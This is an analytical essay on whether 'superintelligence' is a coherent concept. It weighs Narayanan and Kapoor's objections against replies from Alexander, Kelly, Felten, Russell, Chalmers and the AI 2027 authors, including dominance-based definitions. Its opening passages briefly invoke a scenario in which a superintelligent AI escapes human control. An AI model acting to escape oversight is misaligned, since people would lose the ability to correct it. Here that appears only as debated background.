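# Forecasters' replies to the claim that superintelligence is an incoherent concept

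## What Narayanan and Kapoor object to in the word superintelligence

Superintelligence is the usual name for a hypothetical AI system that outthinks the best human minds in all areas. Many forecasts and warnings about AI end with a company building such a system, which does things no human team could do and may escape human control. In April 2025 two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, objected that the concept is incoherent in its usual form. If they are right, a forecast of superintelligence fails to describe an event at all, which is a worse problem than getting the date wrong. The forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario centred on superintelligence, replied that the word makes enough sense and refers to something worth preparing for.

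### The two sides and their exchange

Narayanan directs Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Kapoor said on a Carnegie Endowment podcast that his doctoral research at Princeton was about how poorly AI predicts social events such as civil wars. They wrote the book *AI Snake Oil* together. Their normal technology thesis is that AI is a powerful general-purpose technology, like electricity, and that people can and should keep it as a tool under their control. They still expect it to transform the economy, but over decades.

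Daniel Kokotajlo, a philosopher and former OpenAI forecaster, leads the AI Futures Project, a research group based in California according to Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025). Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* lists his four co-authors on *AI 2027* as Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In their scenario, AI takes over programming and then all AI research, and the faster research leads to superintelligence. They are short-timeline forecasters, people who think AI better than the best humans at nearly everything is likely within about a decade. Alexander, a doctor who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, also helped with the group's blog, where he published his reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

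Kokotajlo and Narayanan had already appeared as opposing guests on Undark's podcast *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) when *AI 2027* came out at the start of April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) published *AI as Normal Technology* on 15 April, with a subtitle that offers "an alternative to the vision of AI as a potential superintelligence". The timing was a coincidence. Kokotajlo and Narayanan then debated on the Limitless Podcast, and Bankless also released the recording on 4 June as *AI DEBATE* (2025). Alexander's written reply for the AI Futures Project, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, appeared on 24 July. In September Narayanan and Kapoor published a guide to their thesis in their newsletter, which now has the same title as their essay. On 12 November, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) set down what the two camps agreed on in *Common Ground between AI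 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen writing for the *AI 2027* side.

### The ladder of species

Narayanan and Kapoor make this objection in a few paragraphs in Part II of their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They start with a picture often used by writers who worry about an intelligence explosion (an AI improves its own design, which makes it better at improving its design, and so on). The picture places different species along one spectrum of intelligence, with self-improving AI moving past the human position and continuing upward. It suggests that AI could exceed us by an unfathomable amount.

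For the picture to mean what it seems to mean, animals, people and machines must all have a place on the same line, and their order must stay the same whichever abilities someone tests. The distances must also mean something, because the frightening part is the size of the gap above us, and a ranking alone, like the finishing order of a race, does not show how large the gaps are. Narayanan and Kapoor do not list these requirements separately. They write that intelligence, especially when we compare species, is not well defined, "let alone measurable on a one-dimensional scale".

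Without a single dimension of intelligence, the ranking of two systems can depend on how their skills are weighted. Suppose one system scores 9 at chess and 3 at writing, and another scores 4 and 7. The first leads 12 to 11 if the skills count equally, but the second leads 18 to 15 if writing counts double. The question of which system is more intelligent has no answer until somebody picks the weights, and nothing about the two systems determines what the weights should be.

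That is a real problem for the ladder, but less of one for comparison in general, since a third system with 10 at chess and 8 at writing beats both of the others under any weighting. Kokotajlo's task-based definition relies on this kind of case, because it requires a superintelligence to outperform even the most skilled people at all the cognitive tasks that matter.

### Power, and people with tools

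Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on another objection, that even a good measure of intelligence would measure the wrong thing. They argue that power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", determines AI's effects on the world. They therefore redraw the picture with humanity's power in place of intelligence. People today differ little in their biology from their distant ancestors, but knowledge and tools have enabled them to alter the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor write that, in a sense, modern humans already are "superintelligent" compared with humans who had no technology.

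Narayanan and Kapoor then restate the fear of superintelligence without the word: AI capabilities rise, the more capable systems acquire more power, and people lose control. A society could try to prevent this by keeping highly capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, or it could let them have the power and try to make sure, through alignment, that they don't use it against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor say that people who worry about superintelligence have given up on limiting power and rely entirely on alignment. They themselves would do the opposite. They think the word "intelligence" obscures this choice because it leads readers to confuse what a system can do with what it will be in a position to do.

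Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that AI is more intelligent, in any "useful sense", than people who have AI to help them. They argue that human intelligence is special because people use tools and can absorb other intelligences into their own, so it "cannot be coherently placed on a spectrum of intelligence". On this view, a diagram that puts an unaided human brain on one rung and an AI on the next omits the most important fact about the human, which is that they will be using the AI.

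Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world cognitive tasks to be like chess, where speed of calculation decides the game and a human partner can do little better than defer to the machine. They think that in many tasks chance sets a minimum error rate, which they call "irreducible error", and that people already perform close to it. Their two examples are forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at either, particularly when the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools.

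### Four charges that are easy to run together

Narayanan and Kapoor use "incoherent" alongside milder criticisms. In the same few pages, they call intelligence and superintelligence "slippery" concepts and complain of a "lack of precision" in the older literature on AI risk. These are different objections, and a reply that answers one may not answer the others.

A concept is *incoherent* if its description contradicts itself, so that nothing could count as falling under it, even in imagination. An example is "a place north of the North Pole". A concept is *vague* if some things clearly fall under it, some clearly don't, and others are borderline. "Bald" is vague, but we can still make true statements about bald men. A concept is *impossible to satisfy* if we understand well enough what would fall under it, but no such thing can exist in the world. Engineers know that nobody will build a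 perpetual-motion machine because they understand what it would have to do. A concept can also be clear and satisfiable but *unhelpful* for the purpose at hand. A pharmacist could sort medicines by the colour of their boxes, but doing so would eventually harm a patient.

To argue that nothing could ever meet a description, one has to understand the description. A critic therefore cannot consistently call the same definition of superintelligence both incoherent and impossible to meet, but can call one definition incoherent and another impossible to meet.

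The lack of a scale for intelligence makes superintelligence incoherent if the word means a certain point on that scale. This may be why Narayanan and Kapoor say only that superintelligence is incoherent "as usually conceptualized". But many people use the word more loosely, for a system that is far ahead of us at most things, and the lack of a scale makes that use vague at worst. Alexander defends this looser use by pointing out that size has the same defects as intelligence, yet people still call some things larger than others.

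The argument about power seems to support only the charge that the word is unhelpful. If power is what matters, then intelligence would be the wrong thing to watch even if someone found a perfect way to measure it. The argument also fits poorly with the charge of incoherence, because Narayanan and Kapoor state the danger in terms of "arbitrarily capable AI systems", and a reader who understands that phrase already understands most of what the forecasters want to say. Alexander wrote for the AI Futures Project that he was not sure how much of a crux the point about intelligence was, since the essay ends up discussing some sort of dangerously capable AI, but he thought the change of vocabulary obscured more than it clarified.

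The comparison with people who use AI is harder to classify. As advice about which comparison to make, it is again an objection that the concept is unhelpful. But it could also be made part of the definition, so that a superintelligence must outperform people who have that same system to help them. A person can always follow the AI's recommendation, so the pair never does worse than the AI alone, if we ignore the time this takes and the chance that the person overrules good advice. No system could then meet the definition. Because this impossibility results only from how the word is defined, it should not worry a forecaster much.

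The prediction about forecasting and persuasion supports a more interesting claim that superintelligence is impossible. It concerns how far AI can surpass human performance, and evidence could overturn it. It also depends on our being able to tell when an AI does better than people at a task.

### What they concede

Narayanan and Kapoor object to the word "superintelligence" even though they accept outright, in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely. They describe a world with AI far more advanced than today's and add that they do not expect progress to stop there. In the Limitless Podcast debate, Narayanan said that they "dispute the whole premise of superintelligence", then immediately added that AI would keep improving on many individual dimensions and would have superhuman abilities of the kind it already has in chess.

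He denied that most tasks resemble chess, and gave writing as a contrasting example. People disagree about what good writing is. Writers are also limited by what they know about the world, and some of the missing knowledge can only come from real experiments. Any text can also only do so much to persuade a reader. More computing power helps little or not at all with these limits. Later in the debate he exempted AI research itself, which he called "a purely computational problem", and perhaps purely robotic tasks. The exemption for AI research is a large one, because *AI 2027* expects the acceleration to start there.

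Kokotajlo had said that under the task-based definition, the margin over the best humans could be small. Narayanan asked why so small an advantage would speed anything up dramatically, but did not object that the definition made no sense. He later said that slightly outperforming humans at most tasks was not what he would call superintelligence. Kokotajlo corrected him, saying that the definition requires beating the *best* humans at *all* relevant tasks. Narayanan also described himself as sceptical that superintelligence would ever exist "for some definitions of superintelligence". By this point his objection had shifted from calling the concept incoherent to something between calling superintelligence impossible and calling the concept unhelpful.

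### "Incoherent or impossible"

Alexander headed his section on the concept with the thesis that superintelligence is "somewhere between meaningless and impossible". He answered the charge of meaninglessness with the comparison to size. In a separate subsection on impossibility, he argued that there is no reason to expect the limits of performance to fall exactly at the level of the best humans.

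Two months later Narayanan and Kapoor adopted nearly the same formula. In their guide in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, they call superintelligence "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined". This is a legitimate form of argument, which amounts to saying that every available definition fails in one of those two ways. For example, superintelligence defined as a height on a single scale would be incoherent, and an AI that far outperforms people with AI tools at most real-world work would be impossible. A single coherent definition that some future system could meet would refute the formula, although Narayanan and Kapoor could still object that such a definition is useless.

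It is unclear how much Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis depends on the claim that superintelligence is incoherent. They introduce the claim in a parenthesis, as one of the "basic premises" behind their views on both the economy and safety, and do not argue for it further there. Elsewhere in the guide they say that their thesis holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, where better technical design cannot remove them. If so, the thesis could hold without the premise. (They add in a footnote that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI does achieve self-improvement.) They also describe *AI 2027* as a coherent worldview. It is hard to see how a worldview could be coherent if its central term meant nothing, so they presumably have particular accounts of superintelligence in mind when they call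 it incoherent.

In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to reply to Alexander point by point. They write that his response, though made in good faith, "mostly talks past us", and that he and they see different cruxes. They think they would probably talk past him in turn, so they offer moderated conversations instead, a format they had already used eight to ten times in the past year.

They give self-improvement, the speed at which people adopt AI, and forecasting and persuasion as examples of the misunderstanding. Alexander had argued that evolution on the savannah gave humans no special reason to be as good at forecasting as anything could be. They answer that they never meant biological human ability. Better data, training and tools, including AI, raise what people can do, so the lowest error humans can reach is not fixed either. This correction is fair and clarifies what they are predicting,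 but it bears on the charge of impossibility. None of their examples addresses Alexander's argument that a word can have a meaning without a single scale, and because they refuse to go point by point, they leave that argument unanswered.

In 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor have written mostly about other subjects. In May, in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, they summed up their case on jobs as an argument about the slow spread of new technology, and their case on misuse as an argument about whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. Neither argument depends on what superintelligence means. In the newsletter's motto, they still promise to analyse AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". The 2026 titles on their list of their most important essays concern software engineers, legal services, government intervention and the testing of AI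 agents, and none mentions superintelligence. They are expanding the original essay into a book, which they planned to finish in late 2026 and publish in 2027.

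## The comparison with size: how a vague concept can have clear cases

Alexander took his argument that a word can have a meaning without a single scale from an April Fools' joke by nine researchers, several of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel, Brundage and colleagues, 2017) offers seven proofs that no machine can ever be larger than a human being. It takes the usual objections to superintelligence and replaces intelligence with size. Readers know that some machines, such as buses, are larger than people, so they know from the start that each proof contains a mistake, and may start to wonder whether the original objection contains the same one.

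### Seven proofs about large machines

The second proof bears most directly on Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that intelligence is not well defined. A supersized machine would have to pass some threshold of "human-level largeness", and Garfinkel and colleagues ask whether that means an average person's height, volume, weight, or the logarithm of girth multiplied by the square of height. There are infinitely many such measures, and people who predict supersized machines haven't picked one. The mock conclusion is that every future machine will be larger than humans by some measures and smaller by others, as machines are today, so the predictions are "not even wrong". In a footnote, they allow that some existing machines, such as lamp posts, exceed human size in narrow dimensions.

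In the third proof, humans have "universal largeness". They can stand on chairs, climb on each other's shoulders or put on a thick sweater, so human size has no upper limit and no machine could exceed it. People argue in the same way that the human mind can work out anything, given enough time and paper. The fifth proof, that a machine and a human together are always larger than the machine alone, resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's point about people who use AI.

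The other four parody objections have little to do with scales. The first is that nobody fully understands how an embryo grows into an adult, so nobody can build anything larger than an adult. The second is that our ancestors had good reason to fear large rivals, so the fear of large machines is irrational and the machines are impossible. The third is that machines might take up a lot of space but could never be "larger than life", which is the kind of largeness that matters. The last is a proof based on quantum mechanics and Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which is left unfinished because the details are too technical. Some of the serious arguments being parodied are almost as ambitious. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, cites J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine.

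As part of their parody, Garfinkel and colleagues also explain why they try to prove that supersized machines are impossible, rather than just unlikely to arrive soon. Their stated reason is that many people who worry about these machines already accept that they are unlikely soon, but think that distant or improbable dangers still deserve preparation. Many people who worry about superintelligence hold the same view, so arguing only that it is a long way off does not answer them.

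### What a bad proof about size can establish

The joke relies on a standard way of testing an argument: keep its form, change its subject, and see whether it now leads from true premises to a false conclusion. The original argument starts from the premise that intelligence has many measures and no agreed way of combining them, and concludes that no machine could be more intelligent than a human. To get from one to the other, it needs a further premise, that no comparison is ever true when a quality has many measures and no agreed way of combining them. Size is a counterexample to that premise. (Narayanan and Kapoor never state it, and may not believe it.)

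Different measures of size can rank two objects differently, but they don't have to. A jumbo jet exceeds a person in height, length, width, volume and mass. The second proof is therefore mistaken where Garfinkel and colleagues write that, given so many measures, any future machine will "surely" be ahead on some and behind on others.

A critic can still argue that intelligence differs from size in some way that matters. The joke can't show that superintelligence is possible, or even that every definition of it makes sense. It defeats one argument for incoherence, the one that Narayanan and Kapoor's remark about a one-dimensional scale most resembles.

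### The snake, the black hole and the tree shrew

In his post for the AI Futures Project, Alexander calls the joke his side's favourite response and adds more hard cases. He asks whether a snake forty feet long and six inches wide is larger or smaller than a human, whether a hot air balloon has negative size if we go by weight, and whether a black hole a millimetre across with the mass of a planet is large. He writes that such puzzles matter in only a few real-life edge cases, and that people should confidently say a jumbo jet is larger than a human.

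If the snake were a cylinder, its volume would be almost eight cubic feet, about three times that of an adult man, and it would weigh roughly three times as much. The man is larger only in width and standing height, so the comparison is less puzzling than it looks. The black hole is a harder case, because it is far smaller than a person by one measure and far larger by another. Two things can therefore be extremely different in size without either being clearly larger, if each is far larger by a different measure.

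Alexander then applies the lesson to minds. There is no meaningful answer to whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, he writes, but at the extremes, Mozart is "definitely smarter than a tree shrew". He thinks this is a very important fact about both Mozart and tree shrews, and that nobody could make good predictions about either without it. If the world had only ever contained tree shrews, and Mozart were due in a few years, the way to talk about his arrival would be to say that something more intelligent was coming. Alexander expects plenty of arguments about the senses in which some AI is smarter or dumber than some human. He also expects AIs so far ahead that these arguments no longer matter, illustrating this with Agent-5, an AI in the *AI 2027* scenario.

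His phrase "at the tails" needs correcting in light of his own black hole example. Mozart and the shrew are a clear case because nearly all the differences that anyone cares about favour Mozart, not just because the two are far apart. The shrew was presumably better at catching insects, and giving this skill little weight is a choice, though one that almost everybody would make.

### Dominance

Dominance is the case in which nobody has to decide anything about weights. Suppose there are *n* tasks, and that one system has scores x₁, x₂, …, xₙ and another has y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. The first system dominates the second if xᵢ ≥ yᵢ on every task and xⱼ > yⱼ on at least one. To combine the scores into a total, we give each task a positive weight wᵢ that expresses how much it matters. The first system's lead is then

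w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ).

If the first system dominates, none of these terms is negative and at least one is positive, so it leads whatever the weights are. If it is behind on even one task, a large enough weight on that task will put it behind overall. So one system leads for every choice of positive weights exactly when it dominates the other.

The table gives an example with two people, two machines and three tasks.

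| | Scores | Equal weights | First task counts double | Third task counts six times | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 6, 4, 5 | 15 | 21 | 40 | 4 |
| Person B | 4, 7, 5 | 16 | 20 | 41 | 4 |
| Machine M | 9, 8, 9 | 26 | 35 | 71 | 8 |
| Machine N | 10, 10, 3 | 23 | 33 | 38 | 3 |

Whether person A or person B ranks higher depends on the weights. A's lead over B is 2w₁ − 3w₂, so A is ahead only if the first task matters more than one and a half times as much as the second. The ranking of Mozart and Einstein depends on the weights in the same way. Machine M dominates both people, so no positive weights can put either of them ahead of it.

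Machine N is better than M at the first two tasks, but it doesn't dominate anyone. Its lead over A is 4w₁ + 6w₂ − 2w₃, which is negative when w₃ exceeds 2w₁ + 3w₂. If the first two tasks count equally, the third must count more than five times as much as each for A to overtake N. Many people would call such weights unreasonable and say that N is simply better. Some philosophers similarly treat any vague statement as true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its vague words precise. If no task can reasonably count more than four times as much as another, N is better than both people in this looser sense. Mozart also beats the tree shrew in this sense.

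The looser verdict is less secure because it also depends on adding up the scores. If the three tasks are steps in one job, and the job goes only as well as its worst step, N comes last of the four, as the final column shows, but M still comes first. A system that dominates can't fall behind under any rule that never penalises a higher score, so dominance is a much safer basis for a definition than a large average lead.

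Dominance also doesn't require units, because it depends only on who did better at each task. Changing how a task is scored doesn't affect dominance as long as the order stays the same. For the same reason, dominance doesn't show how far ahead the winner is.

### Kelly's case against the ladder

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made the argument about dimensions in earnest in *The AI Cargo Cult*, published on 25 April 2017, just over three weeks after the joke. He was answering people who kept asking him whether AI would become so much smarter than us that humans would go extinct. The copy on his website, The Technium, is titled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* and lists five "heresies" against the prevailing view. The first is that intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept.

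Kelly rejects the ladder of species for much the same reason as Narayanan and Kapoor. If it existed, he writes, we could rank animals as different as a parrot, an octopus, a blue whale and a gorilla by their intelligence, but we have no evidence of such an order. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human can do. He also compares intelligence with complexity, and says we have no way to measure whether a cucumber is more complex than a Boeing 747.

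It is hard to say whether a cucumber, a living thing made of cells that copy themselves, is more or less complex than Alexander's jumbo jet. So even two very different objects may have no clear order in complexity. A concept with many dimensions doesn't automatically have clear cases, and someone who thinks intelligence has them needs to give examples. Mozart and the tree shrew therefore support Alexander's argument better than the jet does, because the jet shows only that such concepts can have clear cases.

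Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of Princeton's CITP, the centre that Narayanan now directs. He makes the argument from dominance with an example from baseball. A centre fielder has to run, throw, judge pitches, hit accurately and hit hard. Felten grants that these are different skills, but every major-league centre fielder is far better than he is at all of them, and so is better at playing centre field. In the same way, one mind could be more intelligent than another by being better in every dimension. He expects machines to overtake people in one dimension after another, with no single moment at which it happens.

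Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought that even this conceded too much. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, agrees that some comparisons are meaningless, such as one between the Go program AlphaGo and Google's search engine. He also makes Felten's point that a machine could exceed us in all relevant dimensions. But he adds that his case doesn't need anything so strong. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than humans, so by Kelly's reasoning humans are not smarter than chimpanzees. He calls this "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, who survive only because we let them. In the terms of the table, humans are to chimpanzees roughly as machine N is to person A, and the missing dominance does the chimpanzees no good. (Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that what hurts the chimpanzees is human power.)

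Alexander put the joke next to Kelly's essay in *Links 5/17* (2017), on Slate Star Codex, the blog he wrote before Astral Codex Ten. He remarked that Kelly sometimes used exactly the arguments the joke parodied. In *Book Review* (2020), on the same blog, he praised Russell's reply to Kelly, and his only complaint about that chapter of Russell's book was that it didn't mention the supersized machines. So when he answered Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025, he used an argument he had held for eight years, with little change.

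The comparison with size fits Kelly better than it fits them, but it doesn't address his second argument. He writes on The Technium that engineers can never optimise every dimension at once, so a mind that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. He predicts that AIs will exceed us in many dimensions, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". Two centuries after the industrial revolution, machines as a class outdo the human body at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. Kelly's prediction is coherent, and it amounts to saying that nothing like machine M will ever exist.

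Kelly's trade-off is real for designers with limited resources, and it gives a reason to expect that a general system will perform worse than a specialised one of the same size and cost. But machine M only has to beat people, and human brains have limited resources too. A designer with more computing power could build a system that is worse than the best specialised system at every task but still better than any human. The designer could also put many specialised systems inside one system and pass each problem to the right one. The record of physical machines is better evidence for Kelly, though few engineers have wanted one machine that does everything a body can do.

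### Chalmers's explosion without intelligence

Seven years before Kelly's essay, Chalmers tried to show that the argument for an intelligence explosion doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good had argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human would also be better at designing machines, and so would set off such an explosion. Chalmers defines superintelligence as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He admits that such terms make sense only if intelligence exists and systems can be compared by it.

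In a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence", Chalmers replaces the word "intelligence" with specific cognitive capacities. His new argument needs three assumptions. First, there is a "self-amplifying" capacity G, meaning that increases in G bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to create systems with G. Second, humans can create systems with more G than they have themselves. Third, G is correlated with some capacity H that we care about, such that large enough increases in G can always produce certain small increases in H. If all three hold, and no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate prevention intervenes, G will explode and H will explode with it. Chalmers suggests that G might be programming ability and H some specific reasoning ability.

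*AI 2027* describes a scenario of this kind, with programming ability as G. Someone who rejects the word "intelligence" can still ask whether better AI programmers would build still better ones, and what other abilities would improve along with programming. Narayanan and Kapoor might well answer no, or not by much, but their disagreement would be about facts.

Chalmers's argument now depends on the correlation between G and H instead of on the word "intelligence". He thinks the correlation is more likely to hold for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy, and he warns that capacities that are correlated in humans may not be correlated in artificial systems. But he replies that the correlation need only hold for some type of system that we could build, not for every possible system. G still needs a scale, because "proportionate" has no meaning without quantities, but a fair measure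 of programming ability is much easier to imagine than a fair measure of intelligence.

### Where intelligence may differ from size

Size has agreed units, so anyone can measure a Boeing 747 and find that it is about seventy metres long, some forty times the height of a person. Intelligence has no agreed units, and nobody can say how many times smarter Mozart was than a tree shrew. Dominance does not help, because it gives only an order, and the ladder of species also needs distances. Chalmers points out that if an argument for an intelligence explosion works on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as a logarithmic measure. Suppose successive machines score 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. On a scale that counts doublings, the same machines score 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is steady growth instead of an explosion. Chalmers would accept only measures that fit our intuitions about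 intelligence well enough, which is sensible but won't persuade someone who distrusts those intuitions.

In his 2017 post on Slate Star Codex, Alexander passed on a remark that, before there were thermometers, people had mocked the idea of measuring temperature because it seemed too complex and subjective. People knew that fire was hotter than ice long before they had degrees, so a comparison can be meaningful before it has units. But temperature turned out to be a single quantity, whereas intelligence may be more like complexity, and we can't tell which it is from the history of thermometers.

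A commenter on Alexander's post for the AI Futures Project called the comparison with size "completely inapt" for another reason. Size has three dimensions, the commenter wrote, and everyone agrees that an object is larger if it is longer, wider and deeper than another, as is often the case. The commenter argued that intelligence would need many more dimensions, that people would never agree the list was complete, and that one healthy adult hardly ever beats another on all of them. A commenter on Felten's post similarly objected that we know the component skills of a centre fielder much better than those of intelligence.

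Some arithmetic supports this objection. If skills were independent of each other, the chance that one of two evenly matched people would beat the other at all of them would be one in four for three skills, and about one in half a million for twenty. Real skills tend to go together, as Alexander notes in a footnote, so dominance is more common than that. Still, even a very strong system can fail to win every task on a long list. A machine with a 99 per cent chance of beating the best humans at any given task has about a 60 per cent chance of winning all of fifty independent tasks, and a 13 per cent chance of winning all of two hundred. Anyone who defines superintelligence by dominance therefore has to be careful about which tasks go on the list, though this doesn't make the concept incoherent.

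Another reader, who mostly agreed with Alexander, thought his examples weakened his case. Alexander had argued that human talent keeps setting new records, since the best person in a village of 100 loses to the best in a city of a million, who loses to the best in the world. The reader answered that these improvements get smaller and smaller. The aircraft carrier *Nimitz* isn't exponentially bigger than the *Titanic*, and Einstein wasn't exponentially smarter than Newton. Someone else argued that if humans were near a limit, the best of them would be bunched together just below it. The reader thought they were bunched together, since Aristotle lived in a world of 50 million people and Einstein in one of billions, yet the two seem roughly comparable. A third commenter attributed this to the size of the human pelvis, which limits the size of every human brain.

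If that is right, the bunching reflects a limit on brains that have to pass through a pelvis, which machines don't have. The example of ships is also weaker evidence against Alexander than the reader supposed. Ships may have levelled off, but *Nimitz* weighs about 100,000 tonnes, more than a million times as much as a person. Levelling off is a good objection to endless growth, but it would keep AI from becoming a clear case only if AI levelled off close to the human level, and the sizes of ships are no evidence about that. The reader suggested that Alexander argue from the physical limits on computers, such as how many transistors fit inside a building, which are much further above the present level than the limits on muscle or brain tissue.

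Alexander's claim is more modest than his jumbo jet comparison might suggest. He only thinks that, because there are so many cognitive skills, most of them probably have a maximum above the current human level. He concedes in a footnote that the limits to forecasting are so poorly understood that they could be anywhere, including exactly where humans are now.

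## Defining superintelligence by the tasks it must win

Someone has to choose the tasks before anyone can check whether one system beats another at all of them. In his debate with Narayanan on the Limitless Podcast in June 2025, Kokotajlo offered a rule for choosing them, under which an AI agent counts as a superintelligence if it beats the best humans, by any margin, at "every important or relevant cognitive task".

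This bar is higher than it may sound. The best chess player, the best tax lawyer and the best novelist are three different people, and the AI has to beat each of them at what that person does best. No human being comes close to doing that. The word "cognitive" leaves out tasks that need a body, such as carrying furniture, and "important or relevant" leaves out trivia. An "agent" pursues goals without someone directing each step. (A few minutes earlier, Kokotajlo had described superintelligence more loosely as "cognitively superior to humans in every relevant way", and had added that it would need less data than people do, think about fifty times as fast and exist in a million copies. He left those extras out of the definition.)

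### Writing and chess

Kokotajlo gave his definition in reply to Narayanan, who argued that few tasks are like chess, where whoever calculates more wins. Narayanan thinks most tasks are like writing, where disagreement about quality, gaps in human knowledge and limits on persuasiveness hold people back.

Kokotajlo replied that even if Narayanan is right that nearly every task has a ceiling just above the best human performance, one system could still narrowly beat the best humans at all of them. Suppose the best living writer scores 94 on some scale of writing, and no possible text could score more than 95. A system that scores 95 has beaten the best writer, so it meets the definition for writing.

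But some tasks don't allow even a narrow win. Two adults who know noughts and crosses will always draw, and so will an adult and a machine, however clever the machine is. If noughts and crosses were on the list, nothing could be a superintelligence. Nobody would put it there, but real jobs include many steps that a competent person already does perfectly, such as copying an address. The definition is easy to repair by requiring the AI only to match the best humans on every task and beat them on at least one.

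The disagreement about good writing is a harder problem, and Kokotajlo didn't address it. His definition replaces a single scale of intelligence with many small scales, one for each task. If a task has no scale, the original objection applies to that task. Suppose three readers rank novelists from best to worst. Ann's order is Austen, Balzac, Chekhov; Ben's is Balzac, Chekhov, Austen; and Cleo's is Chekhov, Austen, Balzac. Two of the three prefer Austen to Balzac, two prefer Balzac to Chekhov, and two prefer Chekhov to Austen. A majority vote picks out no best novelist, so "the best human novelist" seems to refer to nobody.

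The AI could meet the definition by beating each human in turn, so the definition doesn't need a best human. Suppose its novels were compared with Austen's, then Balzac's, then Chekhov's. If at least two of the three readers preferred the AI's novels in each comparison, it would win at writing even though the three humans couldn't be ranked against each other. Readers may be too divided for any writer to do this, and then the definition would be vague about whether the AI had won at writing, which is one item on its list.

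Gaps in knowledge matter least under this definition because they limit people and machines alike. If nobody can know whether a drug works before a trial, the AI only has to use the existing evidence better than the best human doctor does. Kokotajlo accepts that a superintelligence would still have to learn from real-world data and deal with physical bottlenecks.

Narayanan then noticed a tension in what Kokotajlo had told him. Kokotajlo had defended the definition by allowing that AI might be only slightly better than the best people at tasks like writing, but he had defended his forecasts by arguing that AI would probably far surpass the best people in many fields. Kokotajlo pictures a typical field as one where most people work at about the same pace, some very good people take half the time, and the best in the world take a quarter. He thinks that with such a long tail, it would be a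 strange coincidence if the limit lay just above the best person so far. If the best performers were bunched together instead, he would take that as evidence of a ceiling.

He resolved the tension by saying that it depends on the field. He thinks the best researchers are orders of magnitude more productive than typical ones, but guessed that the world's best plumber might be only twice as fast as an ordinary one. These views are consistent, because the definition would set only a minimum for each field. A system could be 1 per cent better than the best writer and ten times better than the best chemist. His evidence from long tails is weaker than he suggests, though. A famous researcher's output also depends on students, equipment and reputation, so a long tail in results doesn't prove a long tail in ability.

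Kokotajlo insisted on *all* relevant tasks, where Narayanan had said "most", and the difference matters a lot in practice. If a job has twenty steps and an AI beats people at fifteen of them, people still do the other five, which limits how fast the job can go. If the AI beats the best people at all twenty, people's abilities are no longer needed for any step. Kokotajlo also counted operating autonomously in the world as a relevant task, so a system that only answers questions would not meet the definition.

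### Slightly better and vastly better

Kokotajlo has often set a higher bar for superintelligence than he did in the debate. Two months earlier, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland 2025), an appendix to *AI 2027*, listed four milestones. A *superhuman coder* does the coding part of AI research thirty times as fast as the company's top coder, and 5 per cent of the company's computing power is enough to run thirty copies for each of its human researchers. A *superhuman AI researcher* does the best human researcher's whole job, with the same advantages in speed and numbers. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is vastly better than the best human at AI research, and an *artificial superintelligence* is vastly better than the best human at every cognitive task.

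Kokotajlo and Lifland measure "vastly" by the gap between the best professional and the median one. The AI's lead over the best must be twice as large as the best professional's lead over the median, counted in doublings. If the best professional is worth four median ones, that is a lead of two doublings. The AI then has to be four doublings above the best, which makes it worth sixteen of the best professionals. (For AI researchers, they also describe the rule as two doublings *more*. That gives the same answer here, but not in a field where the best is worth eight median researchers, since twice three is six and three plus two is five.)

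Kokotajlo's reply about ceilings doesn't work for this stronger definition. If no possible text is much better than the best writer's, no system can be worth sixteen of the best writers. If Narayanan is right about the ceiling, then superintelligence as *AI 2027* defines it would be impossible.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published the *AI Futures Model*, a new forecasting model with looser requirements. A *top-human-expert-dominating AI*, or TED-AI, has to match or beat the leading experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks. An artificial superintelligence again needs twice the lead, also at virtually all tasks. The superhuman AI researcher no longer has to be thirty times faster or more numerous, so that milestone now depends mainly on skill.

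The group also changed how it measures the lead. We are to imagine drawing people without end from the process that produced the human population, as if from parallel Earths. We find what share of them the AI outperforms, and convert that share into standard deviations above the median, as if ability followed a bell curve. Writing *s* for a score in standard deviations, the AI reaches the milestone when

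s(AI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median human)].

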